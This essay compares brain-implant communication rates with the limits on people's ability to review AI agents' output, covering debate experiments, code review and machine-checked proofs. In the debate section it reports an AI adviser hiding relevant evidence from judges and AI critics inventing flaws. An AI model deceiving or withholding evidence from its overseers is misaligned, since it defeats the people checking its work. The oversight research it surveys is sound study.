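Card and colleagues studied a man with ALS who can barely speak intelligibly. Before the implant, he communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to understand him, or at 6.3 by moving a pointer with his head. Using the implant at home, he produced almost 2 million words in more than 3,800 hours. He talked with his family and kept his full-time job.

His own ratings of more than 183,000 sentences are a better guide to daily use than the copying test. He rated 53 percent as exactly right and 26 percent as mostly right, and he corrected another 13 percent himself, which leaves about 8 percent wrong. Some of the rated sentences were long strings of speech, which are less likely to come out perfect.

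After he stops speaking, the software also needs a median of 1.8 seconds to settle on the final text, and about 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. This delay hardly matters when he talks with his family, but the payment that becomes final in 2 seconds would probably go through before the software had settled on the word "stop".

Card and colleagues point out that one man's results may not apply to others. Wires through his skull connect him to a cart of computers, so he can't use the system outside his home, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

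### Moving a pointer

Many trials also measure pointer control, because someone who can move a pointer can use most software. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with paralysis reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The participant in Card and colleagues' trial reached 2.9 bits a second.

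Neuralink reports much higher numbers. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays the company's claim that one participant exceeded 10 bits a second within a week, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. That would mean the participant was pointing at least as well as an able-bodied person. However, the claim is the company's own, and mouse scores depend heavily on the test.

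*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou, 2026) reports a test of a device that needs no surgery. In the test, 48 healthy people wore a headband that picks up electrical signals at the forehead. They clicked by tensing the jaw and moved the pointer with their eyes and forehead, so the headband relied mostly on muscles and only slightly on brain activity.

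| Test | Headband, bits a second | Mouse, bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in a line | 0.35 | 6.03 |
| Targets in a circle | 0.43 | 5.17 |

The mouse was 12 to 17 times faster than the headband. The participants had about an hour of training with the headband and probably years with a mouse, so practice would narrow the gap somewhat. Devices that read brain activity from outside the skull have not done much better, and Pino and colleagues cite earlier results of 0.12 to 0.82 bits a second.

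### Four things called bandwidth

Companies and researchers use "bandwidth" for at least four quantities, given here for Card and colleagues' participant: the number of electrodes in his implant (256), the number of measurements the equipment takes from them (7.7 million a second, or 30,000 per electrode), the rate at which he moves a pointer (2.9 bits a second), and the rate at which he communicates in words (about 4.7 bits a second).

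Doubling the number of electrodes in an implant does not necessarily double what its users can do. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, set a personal record of 9.51 bits a second with a pointer when only 15 percent of his electrodes were working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX.

More electrodes can still help, because the useful signal is faint and spread out. Angle, of the implant company Paradromics, compares the problem to a police camera, which has to take a sharp picture of a car to read the few characters on its number plate. An implant may likewise need to record a great deal of data to recover one word.

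Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second for its device, with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and describes this rate as 10 to 20 times what Neuralink and the academic trials have demonstrated. But its figure is for the information the device collects, so the comparison mixes different quantities. The company is right that delay matters, and that trials with similar speeds in words a minute can have very different delays.

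Even two measurements of pointing may not be comparable. Many implant trials use a grid of tiles, and the usual score treats each correct click as a choice among all of them. On a 6 by 6 grid, a click is worth log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, wherever the pointer started. Pino and colleagues used a formula based on how far the pointer travels and how precisely people click:

bits per click = log₂(distance / width + 1)

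By this formula, moving to the neighbouring tile counts as 1 bit, and moving five tiles along counts as 2.6. If each click takes a second, the same performance scores between 1 and 2.6 bits a second by this formula and 5.2 by the other method. This may explain why Neuralink gives a figure of 8 to 10 bits a second for mouse users, while Pino and colleagues found 5 to 6.

Tile size also affects which method is faster. On a grid of 196 small tiles, Card and colleagues' participant scored 2.9 bits a second with the implant and 0.8 by looking at the tiles while a camera tracked his eyes. On a grid of 36 larger tiles, he scored 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with eye tracking, so a company could make either method look better by choosing the grid.

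### Whether the fingers are the bottleneck

Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Neuralink "the Musk illusion". People do things one after another, but because they could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, they feel as if they could do all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, their estimate for people in general, and say he could use a telephone instead.

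None of the implant results for words reaches 10 bits a second, so they can't show whether the limit is human thought or decoders that are still poor. If someone used an implant to say things of their own choosing at far more than the 160 words a minute of ordinary speech, with few errors, that would be evidence against Zheng and Meister. Neuralink's pointer results are close to 10 bits a second, but a healthy person with a mouse does about as well on that test.

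Angle argues that the body's movements carry far more than that, and that people with paralysis may want to move a robotic arm themselves, even if "bring me the glass" would get them the drink. Zheng and Meister think a few spoken commands would be enough for most of them, because most can still speak. They also suggest describing the surroundings aloud to blind people instead of implanting electrodes in their eyes. Angle accepts that spoken descriptions are probably more useful at present, but doubts they would satisfy someone who wants to see their children's faces.

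This disagreement is about what disabled people should be offered, and Angle has a good case, although his company sells the remedy. The disagreement has little to do with supervising AI agents. Angle writes that if only completing tasks mattered, today's implants would be fast enough, and people could exchange everything they needed with a robot by text.

### What the person means to send

Jiang separates three levels of bandwidth that the debate tends to treat as one. The first is how much brain activity the implant records. The second is how much of that activity software can decode into states, such as a word the person is preparing. The third, smaller still, is how much the person recognises and approves as something they want to say. Improving one level can improve the next, but Jiang expects the gains to shrink because there is a limit to how fast people can form and approve messages.

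In practice, an implant may decode words or movements that the person has not approved. A person choosing between two words may have both active in the brain, and someone may prepare a movement and then cancel it. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing speech can falsely activate an implant. If the manager thought "pay it" and a moment later "no, hold it", an implant that passed on every decoded thought would already have sent the payment.

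An implant user could check each message before it goes out, but this would slow her down. At 160 words a minute, she would take 7.5 seconds to produce a 20-word instruction and another 5 to read it back, for an overall rate of 96 words a minute. An implant ten times as fast would raise the overall rate to about 207. Even an instant one could not raise it above 238, her reading speed. She could skip the check for harmless messages, but she would most want to check payments.

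Approving output already takes implant users some effort. Card and colleagues' participant looks at buttons on a screen to correct and rate his sentences. Neuralink's users had to press a physical button to start and stop decoding, and the company has now tested software that detects when they intend to speak. This is an improvement for people who are losing the use of their hands, but it gives them less control over what counts as speech.

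### Disabled users and healthy operators

The benefit is large for people who can't speak or type. Card and colleagues' participant communicates about nine times as fast as he did with a head-controlled pointer. The benefit is less obvious for people who can talk. The faster of the two typists in the trial by Jude and colleagues is paralysed but can speak, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Dictation would probably be several times faster than the 22 words a minute that person types with the implant, though it wouldn't give them the same privacy.

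In late October 2026, Neuralink's engineers also connected a disabled participant's implant to Grok, the AI system from Musk's company xAI, so that he could give an AI agent tasks to do on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) stresses that this is a prototype tested with one person and that Neuralink has published no figures for its speed, accuracy or reliability.

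None of these trials tested whether an implant would beat a keyboard for a healthy person, and the current results suggest it would not. At Neuralink's 75 words a minute, the manager's 100-word instruction would take 80 seconds and contain about six wrong words. If each correction took 10 seconds, she would need about 138 seconds, compared with 116 for typing. Even an implant that matched dictation would require brain surgery.

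If an implant carried words at ten times the speed of speech, as Musk predicts, an operator's 40-second instruction to an AI agent would take 4 seconds, provided she already knew what to say. She would review the agent's work no faster, because reviewing means taking information in. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech implants only send information out.

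Existing implants that send signals into the brain convey much simpler information than an invoice. Jiang cites a trial in which artificial touch signals helped a person control a robotic arm. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on eye implants, every patient with one is still legally blind. Jiang doubts that anyone could load a skill such as piano playing into a brain, because the skill depends on the particular hands and muscles that learned it. He leaves open whether facts could be written in directly. For now, a manager with an implant would still have to read the 300 payments on a screen.

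## Tests of whether speed or understanding is the limit

Reading 300 payments faster would help the manager only if she could judge them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm overseers long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. If that is right, overseers mainly lack time, and more reviewers, better summaries or slower agents would solve most of the problem.

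Researchers who study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, worry about a comprehension limit. An overseer might study an answer for a month and still not know whether it was right because she lacks the knowledge to judge it. Neither more time nor more overseers with the same knowledge would remove this limit.

An experiment could test whether speed or understanding is the limit by giving the same AI-written work to people with different levels of expertise and varying how long they have to check it. Suppose accountants checking a batch of payments find 40 percent of the bad ones with one minute per payment, 70 percent with five minutes and 95 percent with twenty, while clerks find 40, 50 and 50 percent. The accountants were limited mainly by time, but the clerks gained nothing after five minutes and would need to know more to do better. Researchers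 seem rarely to have varied both time and expertise, but several have varied one of them, or the help that people get from AI.

### Faster text

Research on speed reading tests whether people could understand more per minute if words reached them faster. Rayner and colleagues (2016) reviewed this research in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found that readers understand less as they read faster, and much less above 1,000 words a minute.

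Many speed-reading programs remove the need for eye movements by flashing one word at a time, a technique called rapid serial visual presentation. Di Nocera (2018) cites experiments from the early 1980s in which comprehension fell steadily once the rate passed 250 words a minute, or 240 milliseconds a word. That rate is barely above Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute for ordinary reading.

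Schotter, Tran and Rayner consider the lack of eye movements the "fatal flaw" of these programs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Read this blog post in less than a minute*. Readers need to control the order in which they take in words and how long they spend on each. The researchers expect the programs to be useful only for short or easy texts.

A faster display doesn't remove the limit on reading speed, because much of that limit comes from the time people need to understand the words. Someone who can't follow a text at 500 words a minute may follow it well at 200. If a reviewer can understand the text given enough time, extra hours or extra reviewers should work.

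### More time on hard questions

Extra time helps less when people lack the background. In 2024 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on average. People who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65 percent right, or 74 percent without the questions they later judged flawed.

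Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25 percent right on average. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders worked out only about 12 percent of the answers, and the experts about 53 percent. Years of training therefore helped far more than half an hour of searching. Nobody gave the outsiders a whole day, so the results don't show where their accuracy would level off. The question writers were also trying to defeat outsiders, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work.

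Two later experiments recorded how long people chose to take. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people picked one of two options, saw an AI system's suggestion and picked again. First choices were right 65.4 percent of the time when people took under 2 seconds and 64.6 percent when they took more than 20, though the researchers had expected people who answered within seconds to do worse. Seeing the AI's suggestion helped more than thinking for longer, raising overall accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 percent.

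*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to work out an AI agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. With three kinds, right and wrong answers took about the same time. With the fourth, which described the agent's best next action, right answers took longer (p = 0.029). That could be chance, because four comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine if there were no real differences.

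The flat results may not mean that accuracy had levelled off, because people set their own pace. If they spent longer on harder cases, the extra time may have helped with those cases even though the averages were equal. Experiments that impose a time limit avoid this problem, but those on AI advice mostly measured how much people relied on the AI.

### Judging claims outside one's own field

A person who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer might be able to do so with help from another AI system. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, so the judge needs to follow only the point they disagree on.

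*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject.

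Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took about two and a half minutes to read. Others could instead question a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true.

| What people had to help them | Right before | Right after |
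|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, in groups that went on to discuss it | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| The discussion itself | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| A debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks because that group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Tossing a coin after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The people who later discussed the debate started near chance and gained 11 points from reading it, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across the two groups, about 61 percent chose correctly after a debate, which is better than guessing but too low for a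 manager to rely on when paying suppliers.

People had some idea of when they were right. Among the 28 percent who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three-quarters had chosen correctly. A company could accept only the confident judgements, but it would need someone else to judge the remaining 72 percent.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern among people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent, to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were also more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. In one experiment, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence.

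In all these comparisons, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The assistants people use normally argue for the answer they have reached, which may be right far more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with an adviser that argues for its own answer. People who got extra help in judging what the model told them were no more accurate overall than people who simply consulted it. The researchers tried only simple methods, on questions with two possible answers, but they knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had beaten simply consulting a strong model.

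*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. It also cites a 2025 study of oversight in four games, one involving malicious code. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger. If that holds outside games, these methods extend what a person can judge but will not keep up with better models indefinitely.

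*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. The study did not vary how long the experts had, so it is unclear whether they would have caught more with more time.

Finding a flaw can take less skill than solving the problem, which is another reason for optimism. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, answered only 15.7 percent of questions correctly, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3 percent of its verdicts on other answers. These judges were AI models, not people. The 95.3 percent figure could also be misleading if most of the answers were wrong, because a critic that objected to everything would then usually be right.

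### More reviewers for the same work

A majority vote among several reviewers is more accurate than a single reviewer if each is better than chance and their mistakes are unrelated. If each reviewer is right 61 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 66 percent of the time, a majority of seven 73 percent, and a majority of 101 about 99 percent. The votes in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were right 62.5 and 65.3 percent of the time, roughly what this calculation gives for small groups.

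A majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer if each reviewer does slightly worse than chance. People who had a single adviser were right 48.8 percent of the time. At that rate, a majority of three is right 48 percent of the time and a majority of 101 only 40 percent. Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they share a false belief or have read the same misleading summary, and then a large majority is hardly more reliable than one person. So a company needs to know how accurate one reviewer is before it hires many.

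### Dividing a large change

Code reviewers often divide up a large change because it takes too long for one person, but they have trouble even with changes small enough to read. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, in which 54 percent of reviews missed bugs in changes that were later approved. Reviewers are less effective when they are short of time, when the code is unfamiliar, or when a change mixes several purposes.

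Reviewers can't find many bugs by reading only the lines that changed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced each of 1,800 human-found bugs to the change that introduced it. Only 46.1 percent of the bugs in public projects were visible in the changed lines, and 22.8 percent of those in two very large company code bases. To find the others, a reviewer would have to look elsewhere in the code, run the program or know something about the project.

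The researchers used these changes to test AI reviewers. This came close to the full test of time against ability, but with software in place of people. On the public projects, more reasoning raised one model's success rate from 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 raised the rate from 47.7 to 71.9 percent, at about 2.4 times the cost. Effort and ability both helped, but improving ability cost much less. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines, and they fell as changes got larger.

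If ten people each review 1,000 lines of a 10,000-line change, and a fault depends on two lines that are each equally likely to be anywhere in it, there is a one in ten chance that the same reviewer gets both lines. Otherwise, two reviewers each see a line that looks fine on its own. Splitting the 300 payments among ten clerks has the same effect, because two copies of an invoice would go to different clerks about nine times in ten.

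Giving reviewers overlapping shares can close part of this gap. If a company cuts the change into quarters and gives each of six reviewers a different pair of quarters, then for any two lines, at least one reviewer sees both. But the six read 30,000 lines in total, three times as many as in the ten-way split, and each reads five times as much. If a fault depends on three lines in three different quarters, there is still no reviewer who sees all three. Three randomly placed lines fall in different quarters about 38 percent of the time.

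At 20 to 40 lines a minute, one person could read the whole change in four to eight hours, so time alone doesn't rule out a single reader. But that person would have to remember how line 300 affects line 9,000. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) notes that large changes across many files, and bugs with causes in several places, often exceed reviewers' working memory.

Programmers can make it safer to divide checking among several people by building the software from parts that interact only in ways they have written down. Ten people can then check the parts against their descriptions while one person checks that the descriptions fit together. The remaining risk is that parts interact in a way nobody described.

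Splitting a code change doesn't necessarily help reviewers, even when its parts are separate. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a controlled experiment in which reviewers who received a change in smaller, self-contained pieces found no more defects than those who received it whole, and didn't understand the reasons for it any better. The changes were of average size, so splitting might matter more for very large ones.

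### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers a way to avoid reading most of the work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of heavy computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Experts typically need months or years to review a single major result, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of grading long AI proofs that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

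OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the statement to prove and the steps that lead to it. The computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if one doesn't. This check takes no mathematician's time, and the length of the proof hardly matters.

Checks of this kind matter because experts and AI developers can both be wrong about ordinary proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI had been confident in one attempt that experts later judged incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports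 that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the October release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps, but only about 42 percent of the release's main results had a Lean version.

If that share applies to the 372 families, roughly 216 still need human readers. At one week each, that is more than four years of work for one person, or about a month for 50 people. Finding qualified referees would be harder than hiring 50 mathematicians, since only a few people in the world may know enough about a given subject to referee it.

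Someone also has to read the formal statement, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, which may differ from what the author meant. Suppose a theorem is about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Any claim about such numbers is true because there are none, so Lean will accept a proof. In a real theorem, the contradiction might be hidden across several definitions. A formula copied from a textbook can also change meaning, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

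If a formal proof has 10,000 lines and the statement and its definitions take up 100, a person has to read only 1 percent of it, but those 100 lines need an expert. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* makes the same point about an earlier OpenAI release, for which experts still had to check the translation from ordinary mathematics into code. Experts also have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters. OpenAI staff helped to prepare and formalize the earlier release, and the company says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

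The office manager could use the same approach for rules she can state exactly, such as never paying more than the invoice amount. Software can check that rule for 300 payments or 3 million, but she would have to confirm that the rule covers what she cares about.

### Where the two limits merge

It can be hard to tell which limit someone has reached. A reviewer who misses a fault because she has forgotten line 300 by line 9,000 has reached a limit of understanding, but only because there was so much to read. She would have understood the same fault at once in a 50-line example.

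People can also gain understanding if they have more time. Those who failed the GPQA questions after half an hour might have passed after five years of study, but by then they would have been experts. "However much time" therefore has to mean the time someone could realistically spend. Someone choosing an accounting system could spend a week learning what they need to know, but someone checking a payment that goes out in ten minutes could not.

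People can also reorganise difficult material so that it fits in their heads. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that mathematicians invent better ways of writing problems down because their memory is limited. Napier, for example, found long multiplications tedious and easy to get wrong, so he developed logarithms, which turn them into additions. Grouping also helps. Someone who can compare only ten things at a time can find one item among 10,000 in four rounds, or about 40 comparisons, by choosing among ten groups, then ten smaller groups within the chosen one, down to single items. Aenugu supports the theory with historical examples rather than an experiment. Grouping also helps a reviewer only if the groups are right, because she won't open a fraudulent payment that a summary has put under "routine".

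Working too fast can also reduce understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and saved little time on average. If a company handles a backlog by giving reviewers more AI help, they could therefore end up needing longer for each change. The developers who used ParallelPilot finished more tasks without feeling significantly more in control, which fits that concern. However, a 20-minute session is too short to show a loss of skill.

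The same paper proposes a way to test how well people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team about it without AI assistance, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. Together, the team members would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly and know the main findings well. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. If the team failed, it would have to stop work on that piece until it could pass. A team that passes after three days of reading was short of time, but one that still fails after two months probably has a problem other than lack of time.
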